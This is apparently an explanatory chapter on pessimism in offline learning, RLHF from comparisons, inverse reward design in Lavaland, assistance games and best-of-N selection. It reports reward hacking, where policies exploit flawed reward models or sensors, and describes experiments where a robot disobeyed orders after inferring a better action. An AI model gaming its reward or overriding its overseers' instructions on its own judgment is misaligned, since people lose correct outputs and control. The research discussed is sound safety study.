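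Russo and Van Roy's 2013 paper includes a way to explore "without risking terrible performance". In each round, the system computes the lowest plausible value of every action. It keeps only the actions for which this value is within a chosen margin of the highest one, and applies posterior sampling to those. With a margin of 0.5, the email assistant would exclude sending replies itself, because the lowest plausible value of sending was −1.30, against 0.50 for drafting. Regret now measures the shortfall against the best of the actions it kept, so the assistant can have almost no regret even if it has excluded something this person would have loved.

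## Choosing from a fixed record, with nothing more to learn

So far, a system could try something, see how it went and choose better next time. In what researchers call offline learning, it has to choose using only existing records, with no chance to revise the choice later. For example, a company may have to settle on one reply style for its email assistant before the program ships, using only ratings from users of an older version. Doctors who set a treatment rule from old health records are in much the same position.

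Exploration has no purpose here because the system has no later choices to improve, as in the email assistant's last week of service. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual response is to reverse optimism and subtract a penalty wherever the data are thin. But with no information to gain, the greedy choice seems the obvious one. The penalty therefore needs a justification, since it makes the system avoid poorly covered options even if they are very good.

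### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the company has ratings for eleven reply styles. A thousand users rated the familiar style, which has a true average of 0.5. Each of the other ten has one rating and a true average of 0. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The familiar style's average in the record will be very close to 0.5, but the highest of the other ten ratings will be about 1.5 on average. The greedy choice is therefore one of the ten poor styles about 97% of the time.

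No single rating is biased. The bias comes from picking the highest one, as Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain. Let $r(a)$ be the true average of option $a$, $\hat r(a)$ its average in the record, $a^*$ the best option and $\hat a$ the greedy choice. Since $\hat r(\hat a)$ is at least $\hat r(a^*)$, the loss $r(a^*) - r(\hat a)$ is at most

$$\big[\hat r(\hat a) - r(\hat a)\big] + \big[r(a^*) - \hat r(a^*)\big].$$

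The second bracket averages zero because $a^*$ does not depend on the ratings. The first bracket is positive on average because the greedy rule picks the option with the highest $\hat r$, which tends to be one whose value was overestimated by chance. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the choice and the errors. The problem is worse in tasks with many steps, where a record is less likely to include every situation often enough.

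### Covering one good option is enough

Let $b(a)$ be the penalty that a pessimistic system subtracts from the average of option $a$, and suppose the penalties are large enough that every $\hat r(a)$ lies within $b(a)$ of the truth. If $\hat a$ now stands for the pessimistic choice, then

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \;\le\; r(a^*) - \big[\hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a)\big] \;\le\; r(a^*) - \big[\hat r(a^*) - b(a^*)\big] \;\le\; 2b(a^*).$$

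The first step holds because the lower bound for $\hat a$ is no higher than its true value, and the second because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. Only the best option's penalty remains at the end, so it doesn't matter how little data the record has on the others.

If the penalty for each of the eleven styles is 3.28 divided by the square root of its number of ratings, then with at least 95% probability no style's estimate is off by more than its penalty. The familiar style's penalty is 0.10, so the loss is then at most 0.21. In fact, the pessimistic choice is a poor style in only about one record in a thousand.

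Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with $H$ steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from the estimated value of each action $a$ in each state $s$. With high probability, its loss is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is taken over the situations that the best policy $\pi^*$ reaches in the true world, so only those situations matter. If the best way to clean a kitchen never involves the oven, a robot loses nothing by having no data about ovens. Most earlier theory required the record to cover everything.

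Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure how well the record covers the best option with a number $C^*$. For a single decision, $C^*$ is one divided by the best option's share of the record, so $C^* = 4$ if a quarter of the $N$ results come from that option. A pessimistic system's loss is then of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring logarithms. The same bound holds for its loss relative to any other option, with that option's share in place of the best one's. So even if very few results come from the best option, the system does nearly as well as the best option that the record covers well.

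The greedy choice has no such guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every record size from 500 results up, there is a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 in which the best option makes up more than 90% of the record and the greedy choice still loses almost 0.3 on average.

Their paper also shows that pessimism isn't always the best use of a record. If the best option makes up more than half of the record, a system can ignore the rewards and copy the most frequent choice. If the best option makes up 80% of a record of 100 results, the chance that copying fails is below one in a billion. The rule is useless when the best option's share is below half, and no single penalty setting makes pessimism optimal in both situations. In problems with at least two contexts, such as different kinds of user, pessimism is optimal throughout, up to logarithms. Very large penalties turn pessimism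 into copying, so choosing the penalty partly means deciding how far to trust the people who made the record.

### Pessimism about human comparisons

Developers of language models usually have comparisons between answers rather than ratings. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) worked out how to apply pessimism to comparisons. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $s$ is the prompt and $a$ the answer. The usual method finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the raters' choices most likely, then picks the answer with the highest reward under those weights.

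A comparison reveals only how two answers differ. Zhu and colleagues therefore summarise the record by a matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $xx^\top$ over all comparisons, where $x$ is the difference between the two answers' features. Their estimator gives a policy $\pi$ the lowest value that is consistent with the comparisons:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top z_\pi - f\,\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}z_\pi\big\rVert, \qquad z_\pi = \mathbb{E}[\phi(s,\pi(s))] - v.$$

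The second term, the penalty, is large when the policy relies on features that few comparisons tested. Its scale $f$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ with $n$ comparisons. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the formula defined when none of the comparisons tested a particular feature. The formula needs the reference point $v$ because comparisons don't reveal absolute values. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common features in the data.

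They prove that the greedy method can fail with an example of four options, which we can translate to the email assistant:

| Option | True reward |
|---|---|
| Sends replies itself, with a polite sign-off | −0.9 |
| Sends replies itself, without a sign-off | −1.0 |
| Drafts replies, without a sign-off | 0.0 |
| Drafts replies, with a polite sign-off | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between the two sending versions. In the other, a rater compares sending with drafting, both without a sign-off. Raters make some random errors, and there is a 27% chance that this rater mistakenly prefers sending. The most likely weights then score sending above drafting, so the greedy method picks a sending version and loses at least 1. Its average loss stays above 0.1 however many people compare the sign-offs, because only one comparison tests sending against drafting. The pessimistic method's loss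 shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

No rater saw the best option, which is drafting with a sign-off. The pessimistic estimator can still find it, because this option differs from plain drafting only in the sign-off, and raters compared sign-offs many times. This works only if a sign-off is worth the same in a draft as in a sent reply, which the linear model assumes. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that more data doesn't remove, and their estimator may be impossible to compute for a neural network. Neural reward models need rougher measures of uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF is a crude substitute for pessimism. Zhu and colleagues defend it because it keeps the trained model near answers that the data cover.

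### When the record covers the wrong options

All these guarantees are good only if the record covers something good. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, asked what happens without that assumption. They studied a family of rules that give each option $i$ the index

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is its average in the record and $n_i$ the number of results. The system takes the option with the highest index. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and $\alpha = 0$ is the greedy rule.

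Xiao and colleagues proved that all three versions are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, provided $\alpha$ isn't too large in either direction. For fixed counts, no rule can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the count for the least-sampled option. With $k$ options, every rule in the family guarantees a loss of at most $12\sqrt{\log(k/\delta)/n_{\min}}$, where $\delta$ is a small number that depends on the counts. The upper bound holds because each index lies within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ of the option's true value, whether $\alpha$ raises or lowers it. The lower bound holds because an option with one rating may be the best of all, in which case a pessimist does badly, or the worst, in which case an optimist does.

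This doesn't contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, who consider the worst case only among problems in which the record covers the best option to a given degree. Xiao and colleagues also include problems in which the record hardly covers that option.

Their example with two groups of options shows how much depends on this. Suppose five reply styles are worth 0.8 and five are worth 0.2. The record has 10,000 ratings for each style in one group and a single rating for each style in the other. With the same noise as before and $\alpha$ equal to −3.26, 0 or 3.26, the average losses are:

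| Rule | Record covers the five good styles | Record covers the five bad styles |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | about 0 | 0.59 |
| Greedy | 0.48 | about 0 |
| Optimistic | 0.60 | about 0 |

In the first case, the pessimistic system picks a good style that it has plenty of data on, while the optimistic one picks a bad style that it has no data on. In the second, the pessimistic system picks a style that 10,000 ratings have shown to be bad.

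Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss in every case. Their proof uses two options and a pair of mirror-image cases. A rule that leans towards option 1 does very well in one case, and a rule that leans towards option 2 does very well in the other. Any single rule falls short in at least one of the two cases, where the ratio of its loss to the best achievable loss grows without limit as data accumulate.

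But the theorem is about ratios, and the losses themselves can be negligible. With 100 results per option, the greedy rule's expected loss in the cases from the proof is below $10^{-12}$. The two-group example is more worrying in practice because a designer who guesses wrong there loses more than half a point.

### How often a record favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues do find a reason to prefer pessimism. It does well if the record covers at least one good option, while optimism needs a record that covers all the options worse than some good one. Suppose a record has very many results for $m$ of $k$ options, chosen at random, and one result for each of the others. They prove that the pessimistic rule has a smaller regret bound than the optimistic one with a probability of at least

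$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

For $k = 10$ and $m = 5$ this is 0.996, because the pessimistic bound is smaller for 251 of the 252 ways to choose which five options are well sampled. The exception is when those five are the worst five. With two options, one of them well sampled, it is only a half. The same comparison holds between the pessimistic and greedy rules.

The 0.996 figure applies to upper bounds on regret, not to actual regret, and the bound for the optimistic rule is often very loose. In half of the 252 patterns, the worst option is among the poorly sampled ones, so the bound equals the gap between the best option and the worst, which no rule's regret can exceed.

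Pessimism does have an advantage on such records because it chooses among the options with more data. The best of five options drawn at random from ten ranks between first and second on average. An optimistic system chooses among the other five based on one result each. If the noise is large compared with the differences between options, as in Xiao and colleagues' simulations, its choice ranks about fifth.

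The simulations support this. With two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best in half of the cases. As the number of options grew, pessimism quickly came to beat both other rules in almost all cases, whether the record covered half of the options well or a quarter. In other tests with 100 options, pessimism did best when either the best or the tenth-best option supplied 30% of the data, and optimism did best when the record contained very little about the top options.

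Real records aren't random samples of patterns. Users mostly keep doing what suits them, which favours pessimism. But a new feature has few ratings because it is new, and a company that has only tried cautious designs has a record full of mediocre ones.

Xiao and colleagues also found a criterion under which pessimism is the right choice. It divides the regret in each case by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value when you already know which option is best. That difficulty is of order $1/\sqrt{n_{a^*}}$, where $n_{a^*}$ is the number of results for the best option. For the pessimistic rule, the ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total sample size.

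The other two rules have no such limit. Suppose the best option beats its only rival by 0.1, and the rival has a single result. As the number of results for the best option grows, the difficulty shrinks towards zero, but the optimistic rule always loses at least 0.05 on average and the greedy rule always loses more than 0.04.

This criterion allows a large loss when the record contains little evidence about the best option, but penalizes even a small one when it contains a lot. Somebody who thinks a system should at least not waste good evidence will find that reasonable. But the criterion gives no reason to expect the evidence to be good, and somebody who fears missing an excellent new option has no reason to adopt it.

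### The Bayesian case for the greedy choice

The greedy rule in these comparisons uses raw averages. A Bayesian system would use posterior means, which alone determine expected reward in a single decision. So if the prior is right, no rule can have a lower average loss over the worlds the prior allows than choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, restates this objection to pessimism. An earlier paper, *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024), adds that the greedy and pessimistic rules agree when every option is equally uncertain.

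The prior also corrects for lucky ratings. Suppose the company believes, before seeing any ratings, that styles have values around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single rating moves the estimate only a fifth of the way from 0 to the rating, so a rating of 1.5 gives an estimate of 0.3. A thousand ratings move it almost all the way to their average. With these estimates, the greedy choice among the eleven styles is poor about 6% of the time instead of 97%, without any penalty.

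But the result depends heavily on the prior. If the company had expected values around 1 instead of 0, a style with a single rating of 0 would get an estimate of 0.8. The greedy choice would then almost always be one of the poor styles. The familiar style's estimate would barely change, since a thousand ratings outweigh the prior. A mistaken prior distorts estimates most for options with little data, and the greedy rule then favours the options that the prior overrates.

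Aouali reports that the greedy method performed well in experiments with a wrong prior, but leaves formal guarantees for that case as an open question. Posterior sampling from a fixed record has a similar trade-off. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) analyses a version that needs no penalty, but acknowledges that its guarantee covers the average over the prior, not the worst case. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) restores pessimism by shifting the posterior towards models of the world in which the policy does badly, then sampling from the altered posterior.

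### What would still justify pessimism

A designer who trusts the prior and cares only about the average has no reason to make the system pessimistic, but one who cares especially about bad outcomes might. Suppose one option has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A greedy system chooses the second, which has an 8% chance of a value below −0.5. A pessimistic system chooses the first, giving up 0.1 on average to avoid that risk. That trade may be worthwhile for a company that can't withdraw the product. As with the email assistant's single decision, though, the designer should check that the reward doesn't already count the harm at its full weight.

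Distrust of the system's own probabilities, the other argument from that case, is stronger here. In the same example, if the system overestimates the second option's mean by just over 0.1, the first option is better on average. With dozens of thinly covered options, the prior probably overrates at least one of them by that much. Pessimism then protects against an error that the system can't detect from the record. It still needs a well-covered option that is good enough to fall back on, which the company in the two-group example didn't have when its record covered only bad styles.

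The designer also has to decide how pessimistic to be. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that results can be very sensitive to this setting, and the designer can't tune it by trial once the system has to commit. They set it from a Bayesian credible set, a range that, according to the posterior, contains the true values with a chosen probability. This avoids separate tuning but makes the penalty depend on the same model the designer may doubt.

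This kind of penalty doesn't help if the record measures the wrong thing. Suppose 10,000 users gave a reply style high ratings on its first day, before the recipients took offence at the replies. The penalty would be tiny because it depends only on the number of ratings, so even a pessimistic system would choose that style.

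## Lavaland, where the designer forgot the lava

A robot often has only one piece of evidence about what people want, a reward function that its designer wrote by hand, whereas a company comparing reply styles may have thousands of ratings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She tests her reward function on lawns and dirt paths, and the robot behaves well. The function has no penalty for lava because she never thought of it. When the robot later encounters lava, it goes straight through, because that is the shortest route to the target.

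By 2017, researchers could infer what people want from demonstrations or from answers to questions. Inverse reward design extended this inference to written reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the method to how people understand conversation. If somebody says that some of the apples are red, we assume that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all". The robot likewise compares Alice's reward function with others she could have written.

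### Working backwards from a written reward

Let $\phi(\xi)$ count the cells of each terrain type that a route $\xi$ crosses, and let the weights $w$ give the value of one cell of each type. The route's reward is then $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice has true weights $w^*$ in mind but writes down a proxy, $\tilde w$.

The robot first plans in the training map as if the proxy were correct, and records the average counts $\tilde\phi$ of the resulting routes. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in training, by her true standards:

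$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how good a designer the robot takes her to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate $w$:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, and $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies that Alice could have written.

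Suppose the training map has two routes, one over 10 cells of dirt and the other over 6 cells of grass, and Alice chooses between two proxies, one leading to each route. Dirt is worth −1 per cell, grass is worth either −1 or −3 with equal probability, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Alice writes the proxy that leads to the dirt route. If grass is worth −3, the dirt route is better by 8, and she would write this proxy 98% of the time. If grass is worth −1, the dirt route is worse by 4, and she would write it only 12% of the time, by mistake. The probability that grass is worth −3 therefore rises from 50% to 89%.

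The robot learns nothing comparable about lava, because no route in the training map crosses any. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every term of $Z(w)$. If the prior treats the terrains as independent, the robot's probabilities for the lava weight don't change. This is true even if the proxy includes a weight for lava, since any other weight would have led to the same behaviour in training.

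Computing $Z(w)$ exactly is impractical because it requires solving a separate planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations, one of which uses a limited sample of proxies. The other sums over routes instead of proxies, which amounts to pretending that Alice demonstrated the training behaviour $\beta$ times.

### Four versions of Lavaland

Lavaland is a set of simulated grid maps used to test inverse reward design. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. A literal robot treated the proxy reward as the true reward, while the others used inverse reward design and then planned for the worst case.

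| Version | What the robot observes | Why the literal robot enters lava | Result with inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The designer never considered lava's weight | Less contact with lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agree in training | One sensor reads lava as the target, the other as grass | Less contact with lava |
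| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | The score for lava is arbitrary | Much as in the first two versions |
| Classifier features | The output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target | The classifier mistakes some lava for the target | Worse than with raw observations |

In the reward-hacking version, a proxy based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the robot can't tell which sensor Alice cares about. Worst-case planning therefore sends it to a target that both sensors detect.

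The last two versions are more realistic because the robot has no ready-made feature for lava. In the version with raw observations, the simulated designer fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Many linear formulas on 50 numbers give the same values for these three terrains but different values for lava, so the robot still had useful uncertainty.

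Both the literal robot and the robots using inverse reward design did worse with the classifier. The literal robot had a good chance of finding at least one lava cell the classifier had labelled as target. Inverse reward design had a harder inference problem because its candidate rewards were linear in the raw observations, while the behaviour it had to explain was based on the classifier's terrain labels.

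A reviewer of the conference paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the maps simple toy problems and wanted to see a realistic task with rewards from a real person. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a later study in which 30 people adjusted reward functions until a simulated robot followed a given route. They did this for five grid maps, once with a separate function for each map and once with a single function for all five. Inverse reward design combined the separate functions into one posterior.

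On 100 new maps, the separate functions led to significantly lower regret. Participants finished them faster and rated them easier to write (5.49 versus 2.35 on a seven-point scale). A study with 60 participants and a simulated robot arm gave similar results. In both studies the robot planned with the posterior mean, without pessimism. Presumably that was enough because each earlier map included some of what the others lacked, so little of the new terrain was unfamiliar.

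### What each rule does at the lava

Planning with the mean ignores uncertainty in any single decision, so in Lavaland it would have ignored the uncertainty about lava. The mean reward for lava would simply come from the prior. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that such a robot might still drive through the lava. As far as the robot can tell, the new terrain could just as well be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold.

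The protection came from worst-case planning. The robot draws a set of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and chooses the route whose lowest reward under any of them is highest:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \;\min_{w\in\{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

Suppose one route to the target crosses 12 cells of dirt, each worth −1, and another crosses 7 cells of dirt and one of lava. The posterior for the value of lava is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The lava route is better if lava is worth more than −5, and the probability of that is 69%. The table shows what each rule does if values within two standard deviations of the mean count as plausible. Losses are relative to the better route.

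| Rule | Chance of crossing | Average loss if lava is worth −20 | Average loss if it is worth +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 15 | 0 |
| Optimism | 100% | 15 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling | 69% | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| Pessimism | 0% | 0 | 25 |

An optimistic robot would even go looking for lava. It values each lava cell at 20, so it would cross up to 19 extra cells of dirt to reach another. A robot that uses posterior sampling would probably survive its first trip less than half the time, and if lava destroys it, it can't use what it learned in a later episode.

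In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got much better results by taking the worst case separately at each step than by taking one worst case for the whole route. They suspect this was because the robot had only a sample of the posterior. Suppose a map has two unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward function has an independent 10% chance of giving each terrain a very bad value. With 50 samples, there is a 99% chance that both terrains get a very bad value somewhere in the sample, but only a 40% chance that at least one reward function gives very bad values to both. The stepwise version is also more conservative, because it combines bad values from reward functions that can't all be true.

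In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell defended the pessimism as a stand-in for a better prior. The normal prior, which makes disasters and pleasant surprises equally likely, was chosen for convenience, and a realistic one would give more weight to catastrophic failures. Risk aversion has a similar effect without requiring the designer to specify how likely such failures are. In the example, a robot that expected unfamiliar terrain to be worth less than −5 on average would take the detour even without pessimism.

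*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains a policy for the worst case, but over all proxies that correlate strongly enough with the true reward. The set of plausible rewards therefore depends on an assumed level of correlation, whereas inverse reward design derives it from where the designer tested the robot.

### The worst case depends on what counts as zero

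Like raters' comparisons between answers, Alice's proxy doesn't reveal absolute values. Shifting all the features by a constant leaves the posterior the same but adds a constant to every reward under each $w$. This doesn't affect which action has the highest average reward, but it can change which has the best worst case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. We can add numbers to their example. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. The first makes $a_1$ better than $a_2$ by 4, and the second makes it worse by 1.

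| What counts as zero | Value of $a_1$ | Value of $a_2$ | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary point | 5 or 2 | 1 or 3 | $a_1$ |
| $a_2$ | 4 or −1 | 0 | $a_2$ |
| $a_1$ | 0 | −4 or 1 | $a_1$ |

In every row, the average reward for $a_1$ is 1.5 higher than for $a_2$. But when $a_2$ is the zero point for reward, the pessimistic robot chooses $a_2$ unless $a_1$ is better under every plausible reward function.

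The same shift can send a pessimistic robot into the lava. If the lava route counts as zero, the detour is worth −25 in its worst case, where lava is worth 20, so avoiding the lava looks like the riskier choice.

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" because of this. The sampled reward functions contained arbitrary constants, and these often determined the worst case more than the real differences in reward did. The solution was to subtract a reference value $c_i$ from each sampled reward function:

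$$\max_\xi \;\min_i \;\big[w_i^\top\phi(\xi) - c_i\big].$$

The 2017 paper compares three reference values. The first is the value of the initial state, which makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. The second is the value of the average feature counts from training, which makes it resort to routes like those it took in training. The third is the logarithm of the sum of $\exp(w_i^\top\phi(\xi))$ over all possible routes, which favours routes that compare well with the alternatives under every sampled reward function.

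The training reference did best, probably because the test maps still offered routes much like the training ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the best choice to vary with the situation. Stopping is a sensible fallback on a lawn but could be dangerous on a motorway. The posterior doesn't determine what the robot should do when it doesn't know what people want, so the designer still has to decide.

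### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. This is the case in the example where the pessimistic robot loses 25.

They expected the remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. If Alice could tell the robot exactly what lava is worth, the average value of the trip would be about −5, compared with −7 for always crossing and −12 for always taking the detour. The pessimistic robot, which takes the detour, therefore has more to gain from an answer. But if it also judges questions by their worst case, it won't ask, because the worst answer would still send it on the detour, after the trouble of asking. In that case, someone has to build in the questions separately.

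Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tried the combination on small grid maps. For each map, a simulated designer picked from a short list the reward function that led to the best behaviour. With ten maps at a time, the system identified the true reward function after one question, which the designer answered separately for each map. An earlier method that used a single map needed about 50 questions to come close, and never identified the function completely.

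Until it received the answers, the cautious robot often stayed near its starting point and ignored routes that were both fairly safe and highly rewarding. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". The loss from caution fell sharply only when the robot was almost certain of the reward, and by then a robot that planned for the average did just as well. In these tests, caution was useful mainly as a temporary measure. The simulated designer also knew the true reward function and could use it to compare the candidates, which a real designer could not do.

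### Assistants that keep learning from the person

In inverse reward design, Alice writes one reward function and the robot then acts alone. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share a reward that only the person knows. Everything the person does gives the assistant more evidence about that reward. Until recently, assistance games took so much computation that most experiments had around ten possible goals or fewer.

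*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled this up to more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft without being told the design. A neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. The results below come from a simulated builder and houses that were not used in training. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, shown in its best version.

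| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

AssistanceZero maximises expected reward and has no added pessimism. That works here because a misplaced block loses one point and removing it earns the point back. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant removed the rest. The basic PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early attempts were wrong. It ended up as passive as a very pessimistic system, even though it didn't represent its uncertainty.

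Corrections help only if the assistant interprets them properly. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns building one of two shapes. At one point, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second allows the next block at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person is simply building will treat a side block as only weak evidence for the first shape, raising its probability for that shape from $b$ to at most $2b/(1+b)$.

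The probability rises from 25% to only 40%, so the robot adds a block on top and completes the second shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the second shape. Somebody who wants the first shape therefore can't stop the robot from building the second.

The problem disappears if the robot assumes that people choose their actions partly to inform it. Somebody who wanted the second shape would then put the block on top, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that they want the first. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution when the person and the robot can match actions to goals unambiguously. The robot has no need to be pessimistic in this case because better communication removes the uncertainty.

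All of these methods rely on a model of the person, which may be wrong. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* allows for this in its tests by giving the assistant a different user model from the one that generates the simulated users' behaviour. A model can also leave out something people care about. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell described experiments in which a robot could disobey orders if it inferred that another action was better. Irrelevant features did little harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out. When relevant features were missing, it could become confidently wrong, and it sometimes disobeyed in the first round. A robot whose features don't distinguish lava from dirt would be just as confident when it was about to enter lava, and planning for the worst case wouldn't stop it.

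## Selecting a language model's answers with an imperfect reward model

The robot in Lavaland had only a few kinds of terrain to consider and could keep probabilities for the value of each. A language model can write an enormous number of answers to a single prompt. Developers usually score them with one reward model, which doesn't indicate how reliable each score is.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is the greedy choice among N options, and it requires no further training of the language model. A larger N makes a very good answer more likely to be among them, and the quality of the selected answer improves at first. Beyond some point, the winning score keeps rising while the selected answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization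 or reward hacking.

### Why more choice can make answers worse

Suppose one answer in a thousand, perhaps a long and confident derivation of the wrong result, gets a score so inflated that the system selects such an answer whenever one appears. Among 10 answers, the chance of at least one of these is 1%, so the system mostly benefits from having a choice. The chance rises to 40% among 512 answers and 99% among 5,000.

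If quality and the reward model's errors are independent and both follow bell curves, the chosen answer keeps improving as N grows, though more slowly than with a perfect reward model. A decline requires worse errors, such as rare ones far larger than the usual differences in quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of people because human ratings of so many answers would have been too expensive. The gold model supplied the comparisons for training smaller reward models and then scored the answers that those models selected. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the original language model, which for best-of-N is about $\log N - 1$, or 5.2 for 512 answers. For both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose with the square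 root of the divergence and then levelled off or fell.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later observed the same pattern in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports it for robots that choose among candidate actions.

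An obvious remedy is to collect more comparisons, but this helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model the average gain over the original language model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the bound. For best-of-N, this suggests N can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

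Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, which raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The best achievable gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well. As in the 2022 study, the gold model that judged the answers was itself a reward model, so these experiments can't detect mistakes it shares with the smaller reward models.

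### From curiosity to caution

Pessimism is another remedy, provided the system has some measure of how uncertain each score is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) takes its measure from a technique for optimistic exploration, in which one neural network (the predictor) learns to reproduce the output of another. The predictor does well on familiar situations and badly on new ones, so designers can use its error to reward a system for seeking out new situations. Yu and colleagues use the error as a penalty instead.

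They first let the language model write answers to training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. The reward model turns each answer into an internal representation, and they train the predictor to reproduce the representation at the tenth layer. This requires no information about which answers are correct. At selection time, each answer's score becomes

$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

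where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $T$ the reward model's representation of the answer, $P$ the predictor's attempt to reproduce it, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The system returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the original score.

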